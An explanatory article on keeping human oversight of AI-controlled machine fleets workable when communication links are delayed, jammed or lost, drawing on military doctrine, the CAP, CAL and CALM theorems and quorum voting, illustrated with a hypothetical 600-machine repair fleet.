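# Distributed Command and Control for AI Systems That Must Work Offline

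## How AI systems are commanded from a distance

Distributed command and control is the practice of directing many machines or software agents in several places on behalf of people who are somewhere else. Armies developed much of its vocabulary because they have always had units out of sight of headquarters. The same problem now arises for AI systems that operate robots, vehicles, power equipment or computer networks. The people responsible for these systems can monitor and direct them only over a communication link. If a system halts every time the link fails, it may be useless, but if it keeps working, it does so without live supervision until the link returns.

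A controller is a program, with or without people supervising it, that decides what machines or software agents do. The centre is where people set the rules and supervise. A region is a group of machines or agents that has its own controller and is linked to the centre and to other regions.

A hypothetical fleet of 600 repair machines is run from one centre, with 200 machines in each of three regions. A message and its reply take a total of 20 milliseconds for the near region, 120 for the middle region and 600 for the far region, the last being roughly the delay of a hop through a high-orbit satellite. People at the centre can change the rules at any time, for instance by forbidding work on a type of valve after finding that its labels are wrong. A machine can undo most of its repairs by loosening what it tightened, but it cannot undo others, such as cutting a cable.

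### Command and control

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by rank or assignment, and control as the regulation of forces to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. For machines, command means setting their aims and limits, such as which equipment to repair and what never to touch, and deciding who answers for the result. Control means directing their actions within those limits, for example by sending one machine to a pump or slowing another's drill.

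The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) distinguishes command from control differently. It treats command as the exercise of authority and control as feedback, the flow of information that shows a commander what an action has done and allows the next one to be better. On this view, a centre that sends orders but hears nothing back is not in control. The Army also counts feedback among the elements of control, so the two views are closer than they seem, and both services want information to flow in both directions.

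Command works better than control when communication is lost, because a machine can store an aim or a limit and keep applying it, while a steering correction is useful only if it arrives in time. The Army therefore expects commanders to anticipate periods of intermittent communication and adjust their level of control. However, a stored limit can go out of date. If the centre forbids work on the mislabelled valves while the far region is out of contact, the machines there still have a complete set of rules, with no sign that one of them is now wrong.

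How much contact a system needs depends on the role its supervisors play. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish several roles for people supervising AI robots in power, water and other critical infrastructure. With a "human in the loop", the system cannot proceed without approval, so each action that needs approval must wait for a round trip over the link. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it, which requires live information about the system and a working link for the override. A "human in command" sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for asking for help, and needs contact mainly when one of these changes or a machine reaches a threshold. The paper also allows for full automation, within preset safety constraints, where people are physically too slow, as in balancing an electricity grid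 within milliseconds.

### Who decides, and what the links carry

In a central arrangement, one controller makes all the decisions. *InconLens* (2026) describes the usual version for AI agents, in which a central orchestrator breaks a request into goals, assigns subtasks to worker agents, monitors progress, and decides whether to continue, revise the strategy or end the job. Here, the centre would choose the next repair for each of the 600 machines. It would never send two machines to the same valve by mistake, and it could apply a rule change to its decisions at once, but each decision would have to cross a link.

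A fully distributed system has no central controller. The machines divide the repair work among themselves, and no single broken link stops the work. However, no single location has complete information about the fleet, and a new rule doesn't apply fleet-wide until it has reached every machine.

The regional arrangement sits between these. Three regional controllers each assign work to their own 200 machines, and the centre sets priorities and limits for all three. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, uses the term hybrid for this pattern, in which strategy stays central while lower-level agents have autonomy in carrying it out. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) places such arrangements on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how much of the decision space the downstream agents receive. A fleet's position on this scale can differ from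 one type of decision to another. For example, the machines could choose the order of routine repairs while the centre decides on every cut.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes communication, which is passing messages between agents, from coordination, which is the strategic direction of their actions. A map of the communication links therefore does not show who is in charge. Regional controllers may all be able to reach one another but still take direction only from the centre. If the centre goes offline, they can still exchange messages, but none of them has the authority to decide what to do.

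Five kinds of traffic cross the links. Observations go up to the centre and make up most of the volume when they include camera images. Orders come down and are usually short. For an approval, a machine sends up a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Stop signals are tiny and urgent, and in a layered system each layer has to pass them on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an orchestrator signal its sub-agents to shut down when it shuts down itself. Records of what each machine did, and under which rules, can wait for hours, provided the machine keeps them until the link returns.

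### How links fail

Military writers group bad links under the abbreviation DDIL, for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited. Roughly, a denied link is one that an opponent has blocked, a degraded link works badly, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a limited one carries little data. The wording varies between papers. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments* (Chan, Santry and Hawkins) gives the last word as "limited-bandwidth", and *Future-Proofing the Tactical Edge* (2025) uses the shorter DIL, for disconnected, intermittent and limited. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, argues that the US military should assume that most of its future operations will have poor or no connectivity, and names jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons as possible causes. Mountains, distance and broken equipment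 cause the same problems for civilian systems.

The mildest failure is delay, or latency, which is the time between sending a message and its taking effect at the other end. If each direction takes half the round trip, a new rule reaches the near region after 10 milliseconds, the middle region after 60 and the far region after 300. If every machine begins one step of a repair each second, about 2 steps in the near region, 12 in the middle region and 60 in the far region begin under the old rule after the centre has replaced it. When a person has to stop a machine, their reaction time matters more than the link. Someone who reacts in one second halts a near machine 1.02 seconds after the trouble starts and a far machine after 1.6 seconds.

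A low-bandwidth link can carry a short order but not a video stream. Intermittent contact leaves gaps in communication. Chan and colleagues give the example of a platoon leader who must radio a position every minute from an area with patchy coverage. When reports fail to get through, the commander's information about the platoon's location is late or wrong. Gaps also delay the commander's orders. In *Art and Science of JADC2 Conceptualization from a Navy Perspective*, Nissen and Gallup (2022) expect commanders under DDIL conditions to receive information less often and to wait longer between chances to direct their subordinates.

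Jamming is radio noise that drowns out a signal at the receiver, so an attacker can block one direction of a link without blocking the other. If the attacker jams the far region's receivers, the centre can still monitor the machines there but cannot instruct them. The centre can still send orders when its own receiver is jammed, but it gets no reports back. Many protocols expect an acknowledgement for each message, so jamming one direction often stops communication in both.

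Total loss of contact causes a partition, in which parts of a system keep running but cannot exchange messages. This can happen without an attack, as the 2025 outage of the Starlink satellite network showed. A partition also has a much larger effect than delay. At one step per machine per second, a single region takes 120,000 steps during ten minutes without contact, and the centre can neither see nor prevent them. The near region's fast connection does not help once it is down.

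Some losses of contact are planned, such as when a unit goes silent to hide or a drone flies behind a mountain. Chan and colleagues point out that in these cases authority has to pass to the party that will be disconnected before contact is lost. When a loss is unplanned, someone must first notice it, and they observe that soldiers often do not realise that their radios are impaired.

Nissen and Gallup compared a joint task force, made up of a carrier group, a group of surface ships, an Air Force wing and a Marine force, with and without satellite communications. Losing satellite communications hurt operations within each service less than operations that combined services. This was an analysis of scenarios with the details classified, so it indicates which operations suffer more but not by how much. For the repair fleet, it suggests that work among 200 machines that can still reach each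 other would suffer less than work that depends on agreement across regions.

### What each failure takes from oversight

Oversight here has five parts. People observe what the system is doing, instruct it with new aims or limits, refuse an action before it happens, stop an action under way, and review afterwards what the system did. The EU's AI Act makes part of this list law for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to halt the system in a safe state. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, delayed the duty. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products.

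Each kind of link failure removes a different part.

| Failure | Observing | Instructing | Refusing | Stopping | Reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Shows the past | Late | Works if the machine waits | Fails for actions quicker than the round trip | Intact |
| Low bandwidth | Summaries only | Works | Works, on thin evidence | Works if the signal goes first in the queue | Waits for the upload |
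| Intermittent contact | Has gaps | At next contact | At next contact | Fails during gaps | At next contact |
| Jamming at the region | Works | Lost | Answer never arrives | Lost | Works |
| Jamming at the centre | Lost | Works, unconfirmed | Request never arrives | Works, unconfirmed | Lost until jamming ends |
| Total loss | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Later, from stored records |

Withholding approval and sending a stop command can both keep a machine from acting, but they fail in opposite ways when the link breaks. A machine that must wait for approval does nothing, so work is lost but no unapproved action gets through. A machine that runs until somebody stops it keeps going if the stop signal is lost, and the control centre cannot fix this from its end. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore ask that emergency stops on physical machines remain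 effective even if the network fails, which means that sensors or people on the spot must be able to trigger them.

The timing of a request for approval matters most for repairs that cannot be undone. If an agent commits an irreversible act and asks afterwards, Zhu and Cai write, the exchange is "notification rather than control". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about kill switches and rollbacks, which may not be effective against agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. An agent therefore has to request approval before it begins an irreversible repair.

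Requiring approval before every action would stall the fleet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes matching the form of oversight to an action's risk and reversibility, with approval checkpoints for some actions, live monitoring for others and batch review for the rest. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that a system can keep working by tracing which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and continuing with those that do not. A repair machine waiting for approval to make a cut could keep tightening bolts elsewhere. These methods all depend on someone at the centre being free to answer. The stoppage of robotaxis in San Francisco showed that a working link does not guarantee this.

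### Local and remote models

A machine may also need a network link to make decisions. Its AI model can run on a computer inside the machine, on a server in the region, or in a distant data centre. The largest models need more computing power than a mobile robot can easily carry, so they tend to run in data centres. If the link to a remote model breaks, the machine stops receiving decisions, whereas a machine with a local model loses only central supervision and can keep choosing actions for as long as its power lasts.

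A lost link stops a remote model from controlling a machine, but it is a poor off switch. An arm holding a half-cut pipe does not become safe when the link drops, and what happens next depends on whatever simpler controller is on board. The supervisors and the model may also be on different links, so a machine can lose contact with its supervisors and still have all its abilities because it can reach the model in the data centre.

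Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, work out when a robot with a remote model stalls. Each instruction from the model, such as a point to drive to, keeps the robot busy for a limited time. The next one takes

upload time + the model's computing time + download time + a margin for variation

to arrive. If that sum exceeds the time left on the current instruction, the robot runs out of things to do. Their remedy is to choose where the robot asks: it consults a map of signal strength and sends its next request from a spot with good coverage. In simulation this gave the highest task success of the methods they compared. The remote model only ever supplies goals, and an onboard controller handles motion and safety.

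In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) split the work in a similar way and tested the approach on a real robot arm. A large remote model supplies "what to do", and a small local part uses the current scene to work out "how to do it now". They trained the pair on deliberately outdated images so that old guidance would remain usable. The arm had to put a toy bear into a box, with the target either fixed or shifted by up to 10 centimetres during the reach. The comparison system, VLASH, projects the robot's state forward to the moment of action.

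| Added round-trip delay | Peng and colleagues: fixed / shifted target | VLASH: fixed / shifted target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
| 400 ms | 90% / 90% | 60% / 30% |
| 1,000 ms | 80% / 70% | 0% / 0% |

Each figure rests on ten attempts, so a difference of 10 points is a single attempt, but the gap at a full second of delay is too wide to be luck. A separate simulation suggests why. When guidance from the remote model was delayed, giving the local part a current view of the scene raised success from 80.6% to 94.2%. The far region's 600-millisecond delay falls within the tested range, so a machine there could plausibly work with a remote model as long as the link is slow but not broken. Peng and colleagues warn that a long disconnection can invalidate even the guidance about what to do, and that a real deployment still needs a local fallback.

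## Why a broken link forces a choice between acting and agreeing

A good onboard model lets a machine keep choosing repairs during an outage, but it cannot supply a rule that the centre issued after the link went down. Until the link returns, the region can either continue under its existing rules, which may be out of date, or stop and wait. Better software does not add a third option, for reasons given in a 2002 proof.

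When a link breaks, consistency conflicts with availability. Consistency means that different places agree on shared facts, such as which rules are in force. Availability means that a place can respond to a local event without waiting for another place. A region that acts without contact stays available, but its staleness, which is the age of its information about the centre's latest decisions, increases.

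### The CAP theorem and its proof

In a talk in 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of partitions all at once. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it two years later, and the result became the CAP theorem, after the initials of the three properties. Their definitions are narrower than the everyday meanings of the words:

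- **Consistency** means that all operations fit into a single order in which each one appears to happen at one instant, as if one computer were handling them in turn. A read that begins after a write has finished must return the value written, or a later one.
- **Availability** means that every request reaching a working computer gets a response. The definition sets no limit on how long the response may take.
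- **Partition tolerance** means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

In the repair fleet, the shared fact could be the rule about the mislabelled valves. The centre writes when it changes the rule, and a region reads when it checks the rule before a repair. Suppose a system has all three properties, the rule starts as "allowed", and the link to the far region then loses every message.

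1. The centre changes the rule to "forbidden". By availability, this write finishes even though no message gets out.
2. Afterwards, a machine in the far region checks the rule. By availability, it gets an answer even though no message has come in.
3. Now take a different history, in which the centre never changed the rule. The answer there has to be "allowed", because that is the only value the rule has ever had.
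4. The far region has received the same messages in both histories, namely none. It therefore gives the same answer in both, which is "allowed".
5. In the first history, however, the check began after the change had finished, so consistency requires the answer "forbidden". The system cannot exist.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which holds however capable the region's controller is. An advanced AI might guess that the centre has banned the valves, perhaps because its own machines have found wrong labels, but the guess would be wrong if the people at the centre had seen the same evidence and left the rule alone. Waiting longer doesn't help either. Gilbert and Lynch wrote in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (2012) that the isolated server can either return a response that may be wrong or never return one.

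The first version of the proof assumes that computers have no clocks. Gilbert and Lynch's 2002 paper also proves a version with timers. The three properties still conflict, but timers can limit stale answers to real failures. Without a timer, a controller cannot tell a lost message from a slow one, so a system that always answers will sometimes give stale answers even when the network loses nothing. With a timer and a known maximum delivery time, it can wait for twice that time plus the other end's processing time and then conclude that a message was lost. For the far region, this wait is 600 milliseconds plus processing. The paper also describes a protocol that limits staleness after a failure. Once a period without lost messages has lasted longer than a set time, every later check reflects every change made before that period began.

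### What "pick two of three" gets wrong

Nobody can choose whether a network will fail, as Lee, Bateni and colleagues note in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021), recounting Brewer's own later clarification. The common summary of CAP, "consistency, availability, partition tolerance: pick any two", is therefore misleading, because it suggests that a designer could choose the first two and do without the third. Kleppmann, in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), describes partition tolerance as an assumption about the network, which an algorithm either makes or doesn't. If a system's designers assumed that links never break, the system may do almost anything when one does, including losing data or staying broken after the link returns.

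A system can be both consistent and available while its links work, but it has to give up one of the two during a partition. Real services choose differently. Gilbert and Lynch's 2012 paper gives the example of Chubby, a Google service that other programs use to coordinate their work. Chubby keeps its copies in agreement and would become unavailable if a partition split its servers. Web caches, such as Akamai's, answer quickly from a nearby copy that may be out of date.

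The choice can also differ between parts of a system. In an online shop, the shopping cart can occasionally lose an update, but the billing records have to be right. Some requests, such as one for the first 100 decimal places of pi, don't force the choice because they need no coordination.

### Slow links force a similar choice

CAP applies only when messages fail to get through. The database researcher Daniel Abadi argued that keeping data consistent slows responses even when every link works, and proposed the label PACELC: if there is a Partition, a system trades Availability against Consistency; Else, it trades Latency against Consistency. Latency is the time a user waits for a response. A far-region machine with a working link can check the valve rule with the centre before each repair and wait 600 milliseconds, or use the region's own copy and risk missing a change that is still on its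 way.

The minimum wait depends on how strict the agreement has to be. Kleppmann collects earlier mathematical results on this minimum, which hold for any algorithm.

| Level of consistency | Meaning | Changing a rule | Checking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | The consistency in CAP | Waits for the network | Waits for the network |
| Sequential consistency | Every place sees the same order of operations, possibly late | Waits for the network | Immediate |
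| Causal consistency | No place sees an effect before its cause | Immediate | Immediate |

Sequential consistency sets a minimum only on the sum of the two waiting times, so the designer can swap the two entries in the table. In the arrangement shown, the supervisors wait instead of the machines. Supervisors cannot treat a ban as settled until their message has crossed the network.

Lee and colleagues' 2021 paper illustrates causal consistency with an online bulletin board. Sally posts that her son is missing and later that he has been found, and Joe replies that this is good news. A reader who receives Sally's first post and Joe's reply, but not her second post, will think Joe is pleased about the disappearance. Causal consistency rules this out, and in the fleet it would prevent a region from receiving an exception to a ban before the ban itself.

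Causal consistency is the strongest of these levels that never makes an operation wait for the network, so a region that has to work through an outage can rely on nothing stronger. But it does not enforce a new ban during the outage, because a far region that has received neither the ban nor anything that followed from it is still causally consistent while its machines work on the forbidden valves.

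### Kleppmann's criticism and what survives it

Kleppmann thinks engineers should stop using CAP to justify design decisions, mainly because of how it defines availability. A service that takes a week to respond counts as available, so a system can wait for a partition to be repaired and still meet the definition, as long as the repair eventually comes. The proof therefore works only if a partition can last forever. But if it does last forever, the copies may never agree, so even eventual consistency is impossible. The theorem then no longer separates strict consistency from the looser kinds, which is what people usually cite it for.

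The definition also differs from what engineers mean by "availability". It exempts failed computers, so a system could satisfy it by crashing all its computers. It also requires an answer from every working computer, however isolated. A database with one lead computer may have excellent uptime and still count as unavailable, because a user who cannot reach that computer cannot write data.

Kleppmann offers a repaired version of the theorem. If the network may delay messages without limit and every operation must finish anyway, a check can return a stale value even in a run where every message eventually arrives, because the change and the check may both finish before any message arrives. Eventual consistency remains possible in such runs. He doubts this result is very interesting.

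For machines with deadlines, most of the original argument still holds once availability includes a time limit. If a region has to answer within one second, the partition in the proof needs to last only long enough for the centre to make its change and the region to make its check, so an outage of a few seconds is enough. Kleppmann himself proposes measuring availability as the share of requests answered within a limit such as 500 milliseconds, and sorting operations by whether they take longer as network delay grows. Only those that do not can work offline. Gilbert and Lynch had conceded in 2012 that a sufficiently late response is as bad as none, so the dispute is more about how useful the formal definitions are than about what happens when a link breaks.

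### The CAL theorem: measuring the choice in time

Lee and colleagues' 2021 paper replaces the P in CAP with an L for latency and measures all three quantities as lengths of time. A partition is then the case where latency is infinite. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023) applies the resulting CAL theorem to vehicles and other machines with deadlines.

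In their model, every outside event gets a timestamp from the clock at the place where it enters the system, and each place handles events in the order of their timestamps. For a place *i* that acts and a place *j* that sends it updates, the definitions are:

- **Inconsistency**, Cᵢⱼ, is the timestamp at which an update takes effect at *i* minus the timestamp it had at *j*, for the update with the largest gap. Zero is strong consistency.
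- **Unavailability**, Aᵢ, is the time on *i*'s clock when it processes a request minus the request's timestamp, for the request with the longest wait. Zero means that *i* always responds at once.
- **Apparent latency**, Lᵢⱼ, is the time on *i*'s clock when an update from *j* arrives minus the update's timestamp at *j*, again in the worst case. It combines network delay, computing time, disagreement between the two clocks and any wait at *j*.
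- **Processing offset**, Oᵢ, is how long *i* must hold back its own updates to be sure that it has handled all earlier events. It is often zero.

Suppose a machine requests permission at time t to open a valve, and the region tolerates no inconsistency. Before answering, the region needs every rule change the centre made up to time t. A change made at exactly t arrives at t + L, so the region cannot safely answer before then. It also has to wait out its own processing offset, O, so the total wait is L or O, whichever is larger.

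Now suppose that the region may use information of age C. It needs only the changes made up to t − C, and the last of these arrives at t − C + L. The wait falls to L − C, though never below O. If several places can send changes, the one with the largest L − C sets the wait:

Aᵢ = max(Oᵢ, maxⱼ(Lᵢⱼ − Cᵢⱼ))

The papers use max-plus algebra to express this more compactly, where "adding" two numbers means taking the larger and "multiplying" them means ordinary addition. Delays therefore add up along a chain of links, and the slowest chain determines the wait.

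### Fifty-five minutes without contact

The simplest case has one region, one centre, accurate clocks and a processing offset of zero. The supervisors have decided that the region may act on rules up to 10 minutes old. The link then fails for 55 minutes. If the centre changes a rule just as the link fails, the change arrives 55 minutes later, ignoring the fraction of a second it spends in transit. So L is 55 minutes and C is 10:

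A = max(0, 55 − 10) = 45 minutes

For the first 10 minutes of the outage, the region can work normally because it has every decision the centre made before the failure. After that, it must refuse every step that depends on the rules. A request made just after minute 10 waits 45 minutes, and one made at minute 40 waits 15. If the region instead kept working past the limit, it would be acting on rules 55 minutes old by the end of the outage.

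At one step per second each, the region's 200 machines would take 540,000 steps in the last 45 minutes of the outage. They must either skip those steps or take them under rules older than their supervisors allowed. If the supervisors allowed older rules, the machines would skip fewer steps.

| Oldest rules allowed | Longest refusal in a 55-minute outage | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 55 minutes | 660,000 |
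| 10 minutes | 45 minutes | 540,000 |
| 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 300,000 |
| 55 minutes or more | None | 0 |

Lee and colleagues also recommend using the formula in reverse to decide what network a system needs. If a refusal may last at most 5 minutes and the rules may be at most 10 minutes old, no outage may last longer than 15 minutes. The owners may need a second link to meet that limit.

This calculation assumes that the region always has confirmation of how current its rules are. Silence can't provide it, because the region receives nothing both when the centre has changed nothing and when the centre is out of reach. Paladino, Li and Lee (2026), in *Maxwait*, describe an older remedy, the "null message", whose timestamp confirms that no earlier message is still to come. If the centre sends one every minute and the link fails just before the next is due, the region's last confirmation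 is already almost a minute old. The region then has to stop after about 9 minutes, and the longest refusal grows to about 46 minutes. A lease, authority that expires at a set time unless renewed, can enforce the same kind of limit.

The limit can vary. Gilbert and Lynch's 2012 paper describes an airline booking system that can rely on somewhat old data while most seats are free but needs fresher data as the plane fills. A repair fleet could similarly accept 10-minute-old rules for tightening bolts but require fresher ones before cutting.

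### Tolerating no staleness on a working link

If the supervisors allow no staleness, C is zero and the wait equals the apparent latency. Even a working link then delays every step that depends on the rules.

| Region | Wait if the centre sends continuous updates | Wait if the region asks each time |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Middle | 60 ms | 120 ms |
| Far | 300 ms | 600 ms |

The first column, which follows from the formula, is for a region that holds each request until everything the centre had sent by that moment has had time to arrive. This requires accurate clocks and a constant stream of confirmations. The second column is for a region that sends a question and waits for the reply, which doesn't require the clocks to agree.

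If each step takes a distant machine one second, waiting before each step cuts its output by 23% if it receives continuous updates and by 38% if it has to ask a question each time. The machine could avoid the wait by checking the next step while it works on the current one, but it would then have to tolerate acting on an answer up to a second old.

Clock errors increase apparent latency just as network delay does. If the near region's clock runs 50 milliseconds ahead of the centre's, its apparent latency rises from 10 to 60 milliseconds, and its machines wait as long as those in the middle region. Improving the link would barely help, because the link accounts for only 10 of those 60 milliseconds.

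These figures also assume that changes flow only from the centre to the regions. The centre might instead have to take account of every report from a region before it decides anything, while the region has to take account of every decision from the centre before it reports. If neither side tolerates any staleness, the general version of the calculation gives an infinite wait, because each side waits for something the other might still send. According to Lee and colleagues, the system can avoid this either by tolerating enough staleness somewhere on the loop to cover the whole delay around it, which is 600 milliseconds for the far region, or by using knowledge of the program's structure to show that some messages cannot depend on others.

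### An intersection and a brake pedal

When latency grows, either inconsistency or unavailability must grow too. Lee and colleagues' 2023 paper gives two examples where the right choices are opposite.

The first example is a four-way intersection for autonomous vehicles. Each approaching vehicle sends its position and velocity to a roadside unit, which assigns it a time window to cross. If messages are late, the vehicles should stop. Stopping only causes a delay, but vehicles that disagree about whose turn it is may crash. The designers therefore allow no inconsistency and make the vehicles wait until the network is back.

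The second is a car with a brake pedal and a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. The camera's results reach the brake over a network and can be up to 10 milliseconds out of date. The brake must respond within 3 milliseconds. The camera message's delay plus the pedal software's running time therefore cannot exceed 13 milliseconds, so the image analysis almost certainly cannot run in a distant data centre. If a camera message is late, the brake should respond to the driver's foot without waiting for it.

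Lee and colleagues built software for both choices. One version pauses each component until all earlier messages have arrived, which suits the intersection. The other waits a preset time and then proceeds, which suits the brake. They warn about using the second version at the intersection. A late message arrives out of order and triggers an error routine. But if the network fails completely, nothing arrives out of order, so no error routine runs and each vehicle keeps driving with its own version of events. This makes total failure more dangerous than partial failure, so a region that proceeds after a timeout needs a separate check for prolonged silence.

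*Maxwait* combines the two approaches in a single setting. A component handles an event with timestamp t as soon as it has received everything up to t from every sender, or once its own clock has passed t by a chosen maximum wait. A short maximum makes the component behave like the brake, and an unlimited one makes it behave like the intersection.

Paladino and colleagues consider an unlimited wait the wisest choice in one of their examples. An armed aircraft door inflates an evacuation slide when it opens, so flight attendants look through a porthole for the boarding ramp before they disarm it. If a camera system did this check instead, a door that received a request to open should wait for the camera's report, however long that took.

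The repair fleet has to make both kinds of decision. Cutting a cable is like opening the aircraft door, and stopping a drill when a person steps in front of it is like pressing the brake.

### What the theorems do not show

Neither CAP nor CAL determines which property to sacrifice. In Lee and colleagues' 2021 paper, a cash machine that loses contact with its bank can either refuse to pay out, which annoys customers, or pay and risk overdrawing the account. They call this choice a business decision, since banks earn fees from overdrafts and may accept some risk. They also describe an attacker who disables the bank's network and then makes many withdrawals at nearly the same time. Refusing to pay would prevent that theft, but it would also let anyone who can disable the network shut down the cash machines. The rate of accidental link failures is therefore not enough to settle the policy.

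The theorems describe worst cases and contain no probabilities. If the centre changes a relevant rule about once a day, at random times, roughly 4% of 55-minute outages will include a change. In the other 96%, the region's 45-minute refusal loses work without preventing any harm. A change in the 4% could still be the ban on the mislabelled valves, and the share will be higher if the same event, such as a storm, both breaks the link and prompts new rules. Supervisors have to weigh a certain loss of work against a less likely harm that may be irreversible, so they need estimates of both.

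Consistency also does not make a shared decision good. Before anyone noticed the wrong labels, all three regions agreed with the centre that the valves were safe to work on, and all were wrong. A mistaken order from the centre spreads through working links as efficiently as a correct one, so a region that misses it because of an outage may be the only one still following sound rules.

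## Which decisions need agreement between regions

A region has to choose between acting alone and waiting for agreement only when a decision depends on what is happening in other regions. An isolated region can add a line to its own log without knowing what the others have done, but it cannot safely claim the fleet's only spare crane. Before a link fails, designers need to know which decisions a region can make alone.

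A decision is monotone if later information can extend it but never contradict it. "At least 20 machines have found wrong labels" is monotone because the number of reports can only rise. A report still in transit may make "Fewer than 20 machines have found wrong labels" false, so that decision is not monotone. According to the CALM theorem (consistency as logical monotonicity), a task can give consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotone.

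### An election with three voters

Researchers first proved CALM for a family of database queries. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends it to any task that can be written as a table of inputs and permitted outputs. Its main example is an election between candidates a and b. Each of three voters casts at most one ballot and cannot change it. The output is the candidate with a majority, or "no winner yet".

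| Ballots received | Output | Effect of a later ballot |
|---|---|---|
| a | No winner yet | Makes a the winner, or ties the count |
| a, b | No winner yet | Decides the winner |
| a, a | a wins | None |

This election is monotone, so an official with two ballots for a candidate can announce the winner without waiting for the third. The official can also safely announce "no winner yet", because no later ballot could contradict it.

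Suppose the official has one ballot for each candidate and wants to announce "no majority" as the final result. The third ballot would give one candidate a majority, so the official has to close the polls first. Hellerstein calls closing the polls a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out possibilities. Locks, votes and other coordination mechanisms exist to enforce commitments.

In symbols, i ≤ j means that input j contains everything in input i and possibly more, and o ≤ u means that output u makes every claim that output o makes. A task with a single permitted output f(i) for each input is monotone if

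i ≤ j implies f(i) ≤ f(j)

If this condition fails for some i and j, a place that has received only i may announce f(i) and then receive the rest of j. The only permitted output is now f(j), which omits a claim the place has already made. The place cannot take that claim back, because people or machines may have acted on it. If the condition holds, each output includes all the earlier ones, so no place ever has to take back a claim.

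Some tasks permit several outputs for the same input, as when any of three controllers could become leader. Hellerstein's test for these tasks, "lifted monotonicity", requires that whenever i ≤ j, any finite set of outputs permitted at i has a single output permitted at j that extends them all. Mapping a network passes because partial maps can be combined into a larger map. Choosing a leader fails because no permitted output includes both "near leads" and "far leads".

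A corollary, Complete CAP, covers partitions. During a partition, a task can stay both available and consistent exactly when every combination of answers the separated places might give is part of some permitted overall result. The earlier valve example fails this test because no permitted result contains both the centre's completed ban and the far region's later answer of "allowed".

The three voters can all cast their ballots during a partition, even though each ballot is a commitment. Only one person can cast a given ballot, so the two sides cannot produce conflicting versions of it. In general, a region can make a decision without a link to the others if that decision belongs to it alone.

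### Applying the test to oversight

Hellerstein's examples come from databases and networks, and the following application to human oversight is not from the paper.

| Rule | Passes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a record to the log | Yes | Later records remove nothing |
| Raise an alarm after 20 reports of wrong labels | Yes | The count only rises |
| Cut once two of three supervisors have approved | Yes, if approvals are final | A further reply changes nothing |
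| Halt a job once anyone has ordered it stopped | Yes, if stops are final | A further order changes nothing |
| Act unless permission has been withdrawn | No | A withdrawal may be on its way |
| Start work if nobody has reported a gas leak | No | A report may be on its way |
| Give the only spare crane to one region | No | Two regions may each choose themselves |

The rule "act unless permission has been withdrawn" closely resembles one of Hellerstein's failing examples, a database query that lists every item added and not yet deleted. A new deletion makes the input larger and the answer smaller. A machine that acts because its permission "still stands" assumes that it has seen every withdrawal, even though the centre can still issue more.

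Whether an order can be cancelled matters as much as how a rule is worded. If supervisors can cancel a stop order, "a stop is in force" fails for the same reason as "permission is in force". Designers can avoid this by making every stop final and having supervisors open a new job, with a new number, to resume work. Similarly, they can make a permission reliable by having the centre promise not to withdraw it before a set time. The centre can make this promise without anyone's agreement, but its supervisors cannot change their minds until that time.

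The test guarantees only that nobody will have to retract a conclusion. It does not guarantee that a message will arrive, and even a final stop order has no effect on a region that never receives it.

It is hard to say how much work can proceed without agreement between regions. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) used a language model to classify 13,417 tasks from an occupational database and rated 42% as monotone when several agents share them. This suggests that much ordinary work could continue through an outage, but the figure counts every task equally, and the decisions that matter most for safety may be concentrated in the other 58%.

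*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when AI agents communicate in ordinary language, the meaning of their messages can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. For instance, "at most ten cuts" might become "about ten cuts". The test depends on a record meaning the same thing everywhere, so agents should send approvals, stops and limits as fixed fields, such as a job number and a quantity, rather than as prose.

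### Majority votes among regional controllers

Regions can vote to settle a decision that fails the test. A quorum is the minimum number of controllers that must agree before a decision is valid. With three regional controllers and one vote each, a majority quorum is two.

Suppose the far region loses contact while all three regions want the spare crane. The near and middle regions can still reach each other, so they have two votes and can award the crane. The far region has one vote and must wait, even if it needs the crane most. It can continue with any repairs that don't require a vote.

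The vote prevents conflicting awards because any two majorities of the same group overlap. With three controllers, any two pairs share at least one, and that controller will not vote to give the same crane to two regions. This assumes the controllers are honest, and the system needs stronger arrangements if some are not.

| Controllers | Majority | Can be out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
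| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

Adding a fourth controller raises the majority from two to three, so the group can still lose only one controller and keep working. This is why designers usually choose an odd number. If all three regions lose contact with one another, none of them can award the crane.

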